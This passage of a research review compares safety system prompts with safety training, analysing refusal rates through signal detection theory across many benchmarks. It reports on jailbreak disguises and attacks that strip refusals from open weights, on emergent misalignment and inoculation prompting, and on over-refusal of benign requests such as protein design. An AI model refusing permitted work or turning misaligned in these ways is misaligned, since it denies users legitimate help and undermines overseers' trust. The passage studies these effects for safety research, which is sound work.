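c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability (d') is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one, in standard deviations of the evidence. When d' is 0, the model refuses both kinds equally often. The criterion is the position of the threshold for refusing, relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A lower criterion means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

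A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. If it later refuses 93% and 31%, its d' is still 2 but its c has fallen to −0.5. It refuses more harmful requests only because its threshold for refusing is lower.

The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. They also fail at refusal rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of requests.

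### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures to find out what system prompts change. Ten open-weight models answered 600 harmful requests from HarmBench and XSTest and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, under 72 system prompts. Three proprietary models answered a small sample.

The eight families of system prompt told the model to answer directly, refuse unsafe requests, ask about unclear intent, rely on sufficient evidence, offer safe alternatives, analyse supplied text without obeying it, ignore instructions in outside content, or put higher-ranking instructions first. Each family had three levels of clarity. For example, a vague Refuse prompt was "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." The explicit version named the kinds of request to refuse, and the version with a fallback added what to do when intent was unclear.

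| Factor | Effect on discriminability (partial eta squared) | Effect on criterion (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average criterion was 0.553 under the Answer prompts and 0.302 under the Refuse prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse. To see what that means in practice, take a model with a d' of 2.36, the average under vague prompts. Since z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c:

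- With an Answer prompt, z(H) is 0.63 and z(FA) is −1.73, so the model refuses about 73% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones.
- With a Refuse prompt, z(H) is 0.88 and z(FA) is −1.48, so it refuses about 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones.

A model could also get from 73% to 81% without extra false refusals, but its d' would have to rise by 0.25. The largest significant difference in d' that Gupta and Tanwisuth found between two prompt families was 0.21.

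As the prompts became clearer, the criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Clarity may not be the cause, because the clearer prompts also contain more instructions to refuse, which are enough to explain a lower criterion. The vague Answer prompts don't mention refusing, but one of the Answer prompts with a fallback includes an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests. Fallback versions in several other families contain similar instructions.

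The design probably also understates how far a system prompt can move the criterion. A prompt about ignoring instructions in quoted text has little relevance to a plain harmful question, and even the explicit Answer prompts allow the model to refuse unsafe requests. None of the eight prompt families included an instruction to comply with everything or to refuse whenever in doubt.

Earlier work found a similar pattern in models' internal activations. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested eight small models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions. The activations already separated the two kinds of question well without a safety prompt. Adding one didn't noticeably improve the separation, but it moved the activations for both kinds towards refusal.

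Zheng and colleagues' refusal rates are less uniform. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, Vicuna answered 5% of harmful questions instead of 21%, and refused 8% of harmless ones instead of 1%. By the formulas above, its d' stayed at 3.0 and its criterion fell from 0.7 to −0.1, so only its threshold changed. Orca 2 answered 2% of harmful questions instead of 54%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 4%, and its d' appears to rise from 2.5 to 3.7. That rise is uncertain because it depends on the correction for a rate of zero. If Orca 2's original false refusal rate was about one in 12,000, its d' didn't change, and 100 harmless questions are too few to rule that out.

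### What the model effect contains

Discriminability in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Safety training is only one possible cause of that range, and model size alone is a poor predictor. Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters scored higher (2.82) than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion (2.29).

One pair of models comes close to a comparison before and after training. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by training Llama 3.3 70B further on examples of reasoning, and its d' is 1.3 lower than the original's. This drop in discriminability, apparently caused by the further training, is about six times the largest significant difference between prompt families. But the test cut answers off at 512 tokens, and models trained to reason at length may not have reached a refusal by then, so the true loss could be smaller.

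Filters outside the model also block harmless requests. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter run by the provider blocked 17.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's harder subset before Claude Opus 5 could complete an answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the false refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded empty answers blocked by a provider from their scores, so their figures for proprietary models leave out some of the blocking a customer would encounter.

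The figures for the three proprietary models are also imprecise. These models responded to only 28 to 30 of the refusal requests, and the 28 that all 13 models shared include just eight harmful ones. If a model that had refused all eight under every prompt in a family stopped refusing one, its d' for that family would fall by about 1.3. That is more than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 3.14, so the ranking of the best models is unreliable. The main finding doesn't depend on the proprietary models, because among the ten open-weight models, partial eta squared for prompt family was 0.063 for d' and 0.360 for the criterion.

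The grader was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test. It was given only the answers, and its final labels matched those of one human rater on 72 of 105 answers, or 69%. Most disagreements were over "safe help", in which a model declines or limits its help and offers a safe alternative. The rater found 27 such answers, and the grader gave that label to five of them. Many of these disagreements don't affect d' or c, which depend only on whether an answer is a refusal. The published breakdown implies that the grader and the rater agreed about refusal on between 87% and 90% of the sample. That leaves an error rate of at least 10%, which is large when false refusals are only 4% to 7% of answers. The comparison with the rater also covered only the proprietary models.

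Another problem is that the analysis counts a clarifying question in reply to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, even though the reply does no harm. Across the whole experiment, which included a further test of conflicting instructions, clarifying questions made up 47.4% of answers under the Clarify prompts and 32.3% under the others. The Clarify and Evidence families, whose prompts often tell the model to ask for missing information, were the only two with a significantly lower d' than the Answer family. Their lower scores may result from this counting rule rather than from a poorer ability to recognise harm.

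Even a perfect count of refusals would not measure whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined the activations of GPT-OSS and found that its internal representations of harmfulness and refusal are nearly unrelated. d' was 5.01 when measured on the harmfulness representation, though this isn't directly comparable with Gupta and Tanwisuth's values because the requests differed. A model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

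The finding that models differ in both discriminability and criterion has some independent support. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers. These two error rates would be negatively correlated if the models differed only in criterion, and positively correlated if they differed only in discriminability. The correlation was −0.03, which suggests that both vary, although with 21 models the true value could lie between about −0.46 and 0.41. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

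### Nineteen models on matched biology requests

*RefusalBench* applies the same idea to protein design, with 47 groups of three similar requests. In one group, the user wants a protein that binds to a human growth factor receptor (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin on a US list of regulated agents (dual-use). Nineteen models responded to each request five times. Their overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

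The study ranks the models by Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. Here, J is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A J of 1 means that the model refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and a J of 0 means that it refuses both kinds equally often. The d' and c values for this selection of models are calculated from the published rates, with the usual correction.

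| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
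| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses the most requests but ranks 13th on J, because it refuses nearly everything and barely distinguishes a human protein from a regulated toxin. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first on J. A buyer who took a high refusal rate as a sign of safety would choose Kimi K2.6 over Grok 4.20.

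Youden's J depends on the criterion as well as on discriminability. In the worked example above, switching from an Answer prompt to a Refuse prompt raises J from 0.69 to 0.74 although d' stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher estimated d' than Grok 4.20, but the order is uncertain because Sonnet's true refusal rate on dual-use requests could be as low as 98.4%, which would put its d' at 2.6.

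The same problem affects the study's comparison of Claude versions. J fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.5 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7, which *RefusalBench* calls a calibration regression. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request, so lowering its refusal threshold could only add false refusals. If Opus 4.7 still had a d' of 3.3, its 76.6% refusal rate on benign requests would imply that it refused more than 99.99% of dual-use ones, which 235 runs could not distinguish from 100%. The lower J and d' of Opus 4.7 could therefore come entirely from a lower threshold. Researchers would still have lost access to benign protein work, but in that case the remedy would be to raise the threshold again rather than teach the model more biology.

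All of these measures also need a correct label for each request. The dual-use requests in the main test have a legitimate research purpose, so whether a model should refuse them is debatable. *RefusalBench* also calculates J with 15 explicitly harmful requests instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score then rises from 0.13 to 0.92, and GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. Gemini helps at least partly with most dual-use requests and refuses almost all explicitly harmful ones, which many biologists would consider the right policy.

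### The same requests under other system prompts

*RefusalBench* used one neutral system prompt in its main test. In the smaller comparison on 36 requests, it replaced that prompt with each of four alternatives: no system prompt, a persona of a senior researcher who uses judgement about misuse, a statement that the user is an accredited researcher, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

| Model | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Range (points) |
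|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 35.6% | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7 |

The narrow ranges for the two Claude models are partly a ceiling effect. Both refused every borderline and dual-use request under every system prompt, so only the benign third of the requests could show a difference. On those, Sonnet's refusal rate varied by 20 points, or 6.7 points averaged over all three kinds of request. Sonnet refused benign requests most often when told that the user was an accredited researcher, which one might expect to reduce refusals.

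According to the study, a filter outside the model causes much of this stability. Most of the Claude refusals in this comparison were responses blocked by Anthropic's service, and in the main test 99.8% of them fell under one reason, safety policy. A system prompt can change what a model writes, but it has little influence on a separate filter that reads the request. The narrow ranges therefore describe Anthropic's service as a whole and are weak evidence of how its models would respond to instructions without the filter.

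Nova Pro's refusal rate rose by almost 87 points, to 86.7%, when it was told to refuse when in doubt. This is one of the largest prompt effects in any safety test, but better discrimination can't explain all of it. At that rate, Nova Pro must have refused at least 60% of the benign requests even if it refused all the others, whereas it refused no benign requests under the three other alternatives. The paper's tables break refusals down by risk only for the Claude models, so they don't show how much Nova Pro's d' changed.

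### When moving the criterion is enough

A system prompt that changes only the criterion can still be what a developer needs. Suppose a service receives 100 harmless requests that sound alarming for each harmful one. With the d' of 2.36 from the worked example, switching from an Answer prompt to a Refuse prompt adds about 37 false refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. Those refusals are worth accepting to keep the service from giving out a self-harm method, but not if the worst it would produce is a rude poem. Ordinary requests sound less alarming than those in XSTest, so everyday use would produce fewer false refusals.

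Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any such judgement:

c* = ln(β) / d'

where β is the number of harmless requests per harmful one, divided by the number of false refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. If a harmful answer is as bad as 50 false refusals, β is 100/50 = 2 and c* is 0.29, almost exactly where the Refuse prompts put the average model. If it is only as bad as 27, c* is 0.55, and an Answer prompt is the better choice.

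If a harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, c* falls to −0.98. The model then refuses about 98% of harmful requests but also 42% of harmless ones, and no other threshold would do better overall. A developer who can't accept those refusal rates needs higher discriminability. With a d' of 4 and the same weighting, the best threshold would refuse 99.5% of harmful requests and only 8% of harmless ones.

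Moving the criterion is therefore enough when the model already separates the requests well but has its criterion in the wrong place. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* on a related decision, whether a model should act at all, for instance by calling a tool. Two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini, averaged 65% and 64% across cases where they should call the tool and cases where they shouldn't. Gemma rarely called it and Phi usually did, so they needed opposite corrections.

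Dong and colleagues then steered five models towards acting on five tests, and accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations. When they used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of steering, accuracy fell in only one. Where the test had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as steering. For refusals, *RISA* (2026) likewise found that a higher refusal threshold reduced over-refusal slightly but could weaken safety, and that each model needed its own calibrated threshold.

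These results also show that a structural intervention can be as limited as a system prompt. Dong and colleagues stored the shift in the weights of four models by training them to imitate steered copies of themselves. On six other tests, the models became more ready to act, but their ability to tell when they should did not change significantly.

Training on correct answers improved discriminability. It raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on new questions of the same type, compared with one to five points from moving the criterion. But the improvement did not carry over to the other tests, where training on shuffled answers had similar effects.

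## Safety training compared with safety prompts on refusal and misuse

Safety training often changes refusals more than a system prompt does, but how much it increases refusals of harmless questions depends heavily on the training method. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model. DirectRefusal, which trains a model to refuse at once, cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 35.1% to 24.4% but raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 0.4% to 37.6%. The paper's own method, ThinkSafe, cut harmful answers to 9.1% and raised refusals of harmless questions only to 1.2%.

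Suppose again that a service receives 100 harmless but alarming-sounding requests for each harmful one. DirectRefusal would add about 350 false refusals for each harmful answer it prevented, compared with about three for ThinkSafe, though the ThinkSafe estimate is based on a rise from one false refusal to three among 250 questions.

### How training changes refusal

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same request and teaches it to favour one of them. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

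loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where x is the request, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training may pull the model from its original behaviour. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

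Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied DPO to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench, for instance as role play or as one item in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For each disguised request, they used the refusal as the preferred answer and the harmful answer as the rejected one.

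Consistency training uses the same material without the rejected answers:

1. The model receives the plain request, and the researchers record its refusal.
2. They pair this refusal with the disguised request.
3. They train the model, in a single pass through the data, to give that refusal to the disguised request.

Because the model writes its own target answers, a developer who changes the refusal policy can generate a new training set instead of rewriting an old one. Irpan and colleagues also tested a version that penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the disguised request and on the plain one, measured over the closing text that the two share. For comparison, they also trained the model on refusals from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

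The attack success rates below were measured on 1,068 prompts made by disguising the harmful requests in ClearHarm. The last column averages results on XSTest and on a set of harmless requests written in the style of attacks.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success | Fall (points) | Cohen's h | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – | – | 6.2% |
| Consistency, on answers | 2.9% | 64.9 | 1.59 | 24.5% |
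| DPO | 3.5% | 64.3 | 1.56 | 26.3% |
| Refusals from the older model | 11.2% | 56.6 | 1.25 | 15.0% |
| Consistency, on activations | 52.2% | 15.6 | 0.32 | 11.7% |

DPO and consistency training on answers had almost the same effect and drawbacks. An h of 1.6 is very large, but a prompt can match it on some tasks. The one-sentence reminder that Lei and colleagues added after the question had an h of 1.9 on Llama 3.3 70B, although it restricted topics rather than making the model refuse dangerous requests.

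Consistency training made Gemini answer fewer harmless requests, mainly those that looked like attacks, where the share answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. On XSTest the share fell from 89.5% to 77.9%, but with only 86 questions the two confidence intervals overlap. The model may have learned to treat the style of a disguised attack as a sign of harm. The same training had a much smaller effect on harmless requests in Gemma 2 27B, where the share answered fell by less than three percentage points while attack success fell from 71.3% to 3.5%.

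Irpan and colleagues included no harmless requests in the training data, and they expect adding some would reduce the false refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) supports this for a narrower task. It trained two models to refuse political requests, then added harmless counterparts close to the refusal boundary. False refusals near the boundary fell by 48 points for a Qwen model and 53 for an R1 model, while correct refusals fell by three and four points. Results on XSTest hardly changed, so the harmless examples probably have to resemble the requests the developer wants the model to answer.

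Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the grader. On a sample chosen to be difficult, its labels matched the researchers' own in 91% of cases for harmful answers and 79% for false refusals. The false refusal rates are therefore less reliable than the attack success rates.

### Training on written safety reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and training can target those steps as well as the answer. In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues put an instruction before each harmful request, saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse it. The model then wrote its reasoning and a refusal, and the researchers discarded any results that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe. The model answered harmless requests without the instruction. The researchers then removed the instruction from the harmful examples and trained the model on both sets,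 so that it would refuse harmful requests without being told they were harmful.

ThinkSafe thus stores the effect of a prompt in the weights, as context distillation does. But the original instruction would not work as a system prompt, because it would label every request as harmful. During training, ThinkSafe added it only to requests already known to be harmful. This may be why the method reduced harmful answers without causing many more false refusals, as one would expect from better discriminability between harmful and harmless requests.

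The instruction seems essential. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on safe answers sampled without it, the model did not improve. Its average over three harm tests and XSTest's false refusals was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before training and 4.5% with ThinkSafe. The comparison is imperfect because the version without the instruction kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe, which favours requests the model already handles well.

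The written reasoning helped some models more than others. Removing it from the refusals raised the same average from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but lowered the average from 29.6% to 27.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

Most of the methods in the study also used different training data, so the opening comparison with DirectRefusal reflects the combined effect of method and data. DirectRefusal used 1,000 training examples, and SafePath, which teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a fixed sentence about safety, used 400. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained SafePath on ThinkSafe's requests.

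| Training of Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Fall (points) | Cohen's h | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | – | – | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 10.6 | 0.23 | 37.6% |
| SafePath, original data | 35.2% | −0.2 | 0.00 | 1.2% |
| SafePath, ThinkSafe's requests | 21.8% | 13.3 | 0.30 | 2.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 25.9 | 0.65 | 1.2% |

When each method was trained on its original data, ThinkSafe's harm rate was 26 points lower than SafePath's. When both were trained on the same requests, the gap shrank to 13 points, so about half of ThinkSafe's apparent advantage came from its data. Other published comparisons could be inflated in the same way if each training method uses its own dataset.

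Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training answers and graded the test answers, so ThinkSafe could have learned to satisfy that classifier. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training with WildGuard as the filter, the harm rate on HarmBench was almost unchanged at 9.6%. A weakness shared by both classifiers could still make the measured harm rate too low.

ThinkSafe also reduced harmful answers on Qwen3-32B, from 35.7% to 10.5%, while false refusals rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, STAR-1, which uses reasoning written by a larger model, led to fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe (21.3% compared with 27.1%) but more refusals of harmless questions (12.0% compared with 1.6%).

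### Removing hazardous pretraining data

Data removal changes what a model knows rather than whether it refuses. The developer uses a classifier to find and delete pretraining documents on a dangerous subject, such as pathogen production, then trains a model from scratch on the rest. The resulting model may agree to a dangerous request but give a useless answer.

Removing documents from the pretraining data could make a model safer even if its refusal rate stays the same or falls, so evaluators need to measure how accurate or useful its harmful answers are. Its side effect is lost knowledge in neighbouring harmless fields, such as ordinary microbiology, rather than over-refusal. Isolating the effect of removal takes two pretraining runs that differ only in the deleted documents, which is far more expensive than measuring the effect of a prompt. Removal also can't stop a user from pasting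 the missing information into the conversation, or an agent from finding it with a search tool.

### Prompts and training head to head

In an informal experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment, a student tested whether prompting could replace safety training. The student compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which had little safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, which had more. The system prompts contained a few sentences of general guidance, eight principles, thirty lines of rules, or a combination of these. The student ran each set-up three times with fresh samples, using 200 toxic and 200 harmless requests from OR-Bench in each run.

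With suitable system prompts, the lightly trained model refused toxic requests at rates within 5% of RealSafe's. It refused about half as many of the hardest harmless requests as RealSafe did, and a tenth to a fifth as many of the other harmless ones. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests regardless of its system prompt.

This comparison has several confounds:

- The two models had different foundations, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, so some of the difference may predate the safety training.
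- Only 50 of the harmless requests in each run came from the hardest set. At a refusal rate of 50%, one run has a margin of error of about 14 points.
- The student tried seven combinations of prompts, and the headline describes the ones that worked well. RealSafe was the result of one training recipe, with no similar choice among alternatives.

The training method probably matters most. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with six methods, and its false refusal rate on XSTest ranged from 0.4% to 50.0% depending on the method. XSTest is a different test from OR-Bench, but the wide range suggests that RealSafe's extreme caution came from its particular training rather than from safety training in general.

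Comparisons between released models can't solve this problem, because developers seldom publish the full training process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives this as a reason to start its main experiments from base models, which have had no instruction or safety training. It also found that one released model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. A safety prompt could reduce compliance far more in such a model than in one that already refuses nearly everything.

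*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) shows that the amount a safety prompt can improve results varies widely between models. It tested eight model versions on plain harmful requests with no safety prompt, and six answered safely at least 94.8% of the time. Even a perfect safety prompt could raise those six rates by at most about five percentage points. DeepSeek-7B-Chat answered safely 54.8% of the time, so a perfect prompt could raise its rate by about 45 points.

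Barmina and colleagues' experiment is better matched than the Harvard one because it used the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with and without retraining. It also tested the prompt and the retraining together, and included SORRY-Bench requests rewritten in 19 ways.

| Result | No system prompt | One-line prompt | Long safety prompt | Retrained, no prompt | Retrained, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
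| Complied with SORRY-Bench, original requests | 17.1% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Complied with SORRY-Bench, rewritten requests | 25.4% | 25.4% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Refused harmful XSTest questions | 59.0% | 63.0% | 78.5% | 17.0% | 26.5% |
| Refused harmless XSTest questions | 13.2% | 12.4% | 24.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

The long safety prompt did no better than the one-line prompt on the original requests, but it did better on the rewritten ones, where it cut compliance by 6.4 points (h = 0.15) and the one-line prompt had no effect. The largest drops were on requests that used persuasion. Retraining cut compliance on the rewritten requests by 25.4 points (h = 1.06).

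On XSTest, the long prompt raised refusals of harmful questions by an h of 0.43, while retraining lowered them by 0.90. The prompt mostly made the model more cautious, since its estimated d', which measures how well it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, rose only from 1.3 to 1.5. At 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, the prompt would add about 55 false refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. Retraining reduced the estimated d' to 0.8, though the true value would be higher if the XSTest grader missed some supportive refusals.

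Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. The retrained model refused all 500 new requests on the five subjects covered in training, while the original model refused 96.0% with the long prompt and 90.6% with the single line. But when another model scored the answers for relevance from one to five, the retrained model with the single line averaged 3.37, against 4.52 for the original model with the long prompt. The retrained model sometimes treated a factual question as a crisis, or treated a victim or witness as someone planning violence. All its target answers came from 14 hand-written examples, so it learned their template better than when to apply it.

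Both interventions reduced general ability. Retraining lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 84.4% to 80.2%. The long prompt left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, to 57.1%, compared with 62.1% with the single line.

### Training a model to obey its system prompt

Prompting and training also interact, so their separate effects can't be added. In Barmina and colleagues' experiment, the long prompt raised refusals of harmful XSTest questions by 19.5 points before retraining but by only 9.5 points afterwards. Other kinds of training can make prompts more effective.

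Mu and colleagues trained models to follow rules in system prompts. They used 1,850 prompts from real applications and generated about ten user messages for each, half compatible with the rules and half in conflict with them. They first trained the models on answers from GPT-4o and other instruction data. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer such answers to worse ones. Most of the worse answers came from a weaker model, Mistral 7B, or were responses to the same request under different instructions.

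On System-RuLES, a test in which users try to get the model to break its rules, training raised the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 54.9% to 83.2% (h = 0.63). The trained model did not simply refuse more, since the share of cases in which it did what the rules required also rose, from 70.4% to 84.4%, when no one was trying to break them.

Mu and colleagues also tested methods that need no training on the same model. One fed each answer back to the model with an instruction to edit it to follow the system prompt better. The pass rate on System-RuLES fell slightly, to 50.5%. Another method, classifier-free guidance, computes the model's next-word probabilities with and without the system prompt (or its detailed rules) and amplifies the difference. It raised the pass rate to 64.0%, and combining it with training gave 86.6%.

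The two training stages improved results on different tests. Imitation alone raised the System-RuLES score to 78.7%, but it cut the pass rate from 61.9% to 29.2% on a test that uses long stretches of unrelated text to distract the model from its instructions. Adding DPO raised that pass rate to 81.0%. DPO alone reached 83.3% on the distraction test but barely improved the System-RuLES score. Using only one of these tests would have led to a different choice of training method.

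### Prompts that are present only in use or only in training

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. Lyu and colleagues proposed an early remedy, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", in which the developer leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and restores it when people use the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that this preserves the original refusals better than keeping the prompt in place throughout. A likely reason is that fine-tuning with the safety prompt teaches the model to complete every task even when the prompt is there, which weakens the link between the prompt and caution.

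Another method, BackdoorAlign, deliberately strengthens the link. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers adds safety examples to each customer's data and starts each example with a secret prefix of 150 random tokens. It later puts the same prefix in front of every user's message to trigger the safe behaviour. Here, too, neither the training nor the prompt has its full effect without the other, so testing them separately would underestimate both.

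Inoculation prompting adds a line to the prompt during training and omits it in use, the opposite of Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

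To inoculate a model, trainers add a line to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behaviour. For example, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) told models to write code that would pass the given test but fail on most other inputs. A model that writes such code is then following instructions, so training on it is less likely to make the model behave worse in general. Anthropic has used the technique in reinforcement learning for its production models.

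Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. In all three cases, it prevented misalignment on the usual test questions, but the misalignment returned when the system prompt resembled the inoculation line, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker but still present when the model had written its own training answers or when those answers included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably resembles these milder cases.

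The same study found a similar gap when GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. At most 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%, a difference of about 22 percentage points and a Cohen's h of at least 0.86. Training on insecure code alone, followed by as many as 10,000 harmless conversations, did not remove the misalignment either.

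In these models, a formatting instruction exposed the failure that the training was supposed to fix. Evaluators would normally treat such an instruction as a nuisance variable and might leave it out to save money. Testing a training method therefore requires both standard prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

### New attacks and later fine-tuning

Training against known attacks may not protect a model from new ones. Irpan and colleagues tested a mixture of disguises, some seen in training and some new, so the 2.9% attack success rate doesn't measure protection against new disguises alone. On a separate set of 2,040 human-annotated attack prompts, consistency training cut attack success from 47.2% to 8.4% (h = 0.93). If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average instead of two, which is a real improvement but still easy for a determined person.

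Consistency training also depends on the original model behaving well. Irpan and colleagues removed every case where the model had answered the plain harmful request, because training on those cases would have taught it to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later work in which Africa and Mani found that the method can make existing misalignment worse.

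Attackers who can download a model's weights can also edit them to suppress refusal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that this raised attack success by a factor of three to five across the model sizes tested. A safety prompt offers even less protection, since anyone who runs the model can delete the prompt.

The effect of later fine-tuning is harder to summarise because different graders can show different trends. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary instructions for five passes through the data. Between the first pass and the last, its rate of harmful answers fell while its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose overall. Lee and colleagues used ThinkSafe to repair models after reasoning training, so their results show recovery from earlier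 damage rather than resistance to further training.

### From chat to agents

Results from chat don't transfer directly to agents, which can do harm through their tools. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested safety prompts on 13 models connected to real tool servers and found no consistent benefit. The largest reduction in overall attack success was about 9%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. The prompts worked much better against openly malicious attacks, reducing successful execution of malicious code by an average of 21.5% across the models and credential theft by 21.4%.

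*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) reports better results for safety prompts. It tested seven cases of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. A general safety prompt and a specific one both raised average safety scores, and the specific prompt, which told the agent not to trust outside instructions, raised them more. Seven cases are too few to predict how the prompts would perform against other injections, but the advantage of specific wording is consistent with *MCP-SafetyBench*, where a prompt's effect depended heavily on the type of attack.

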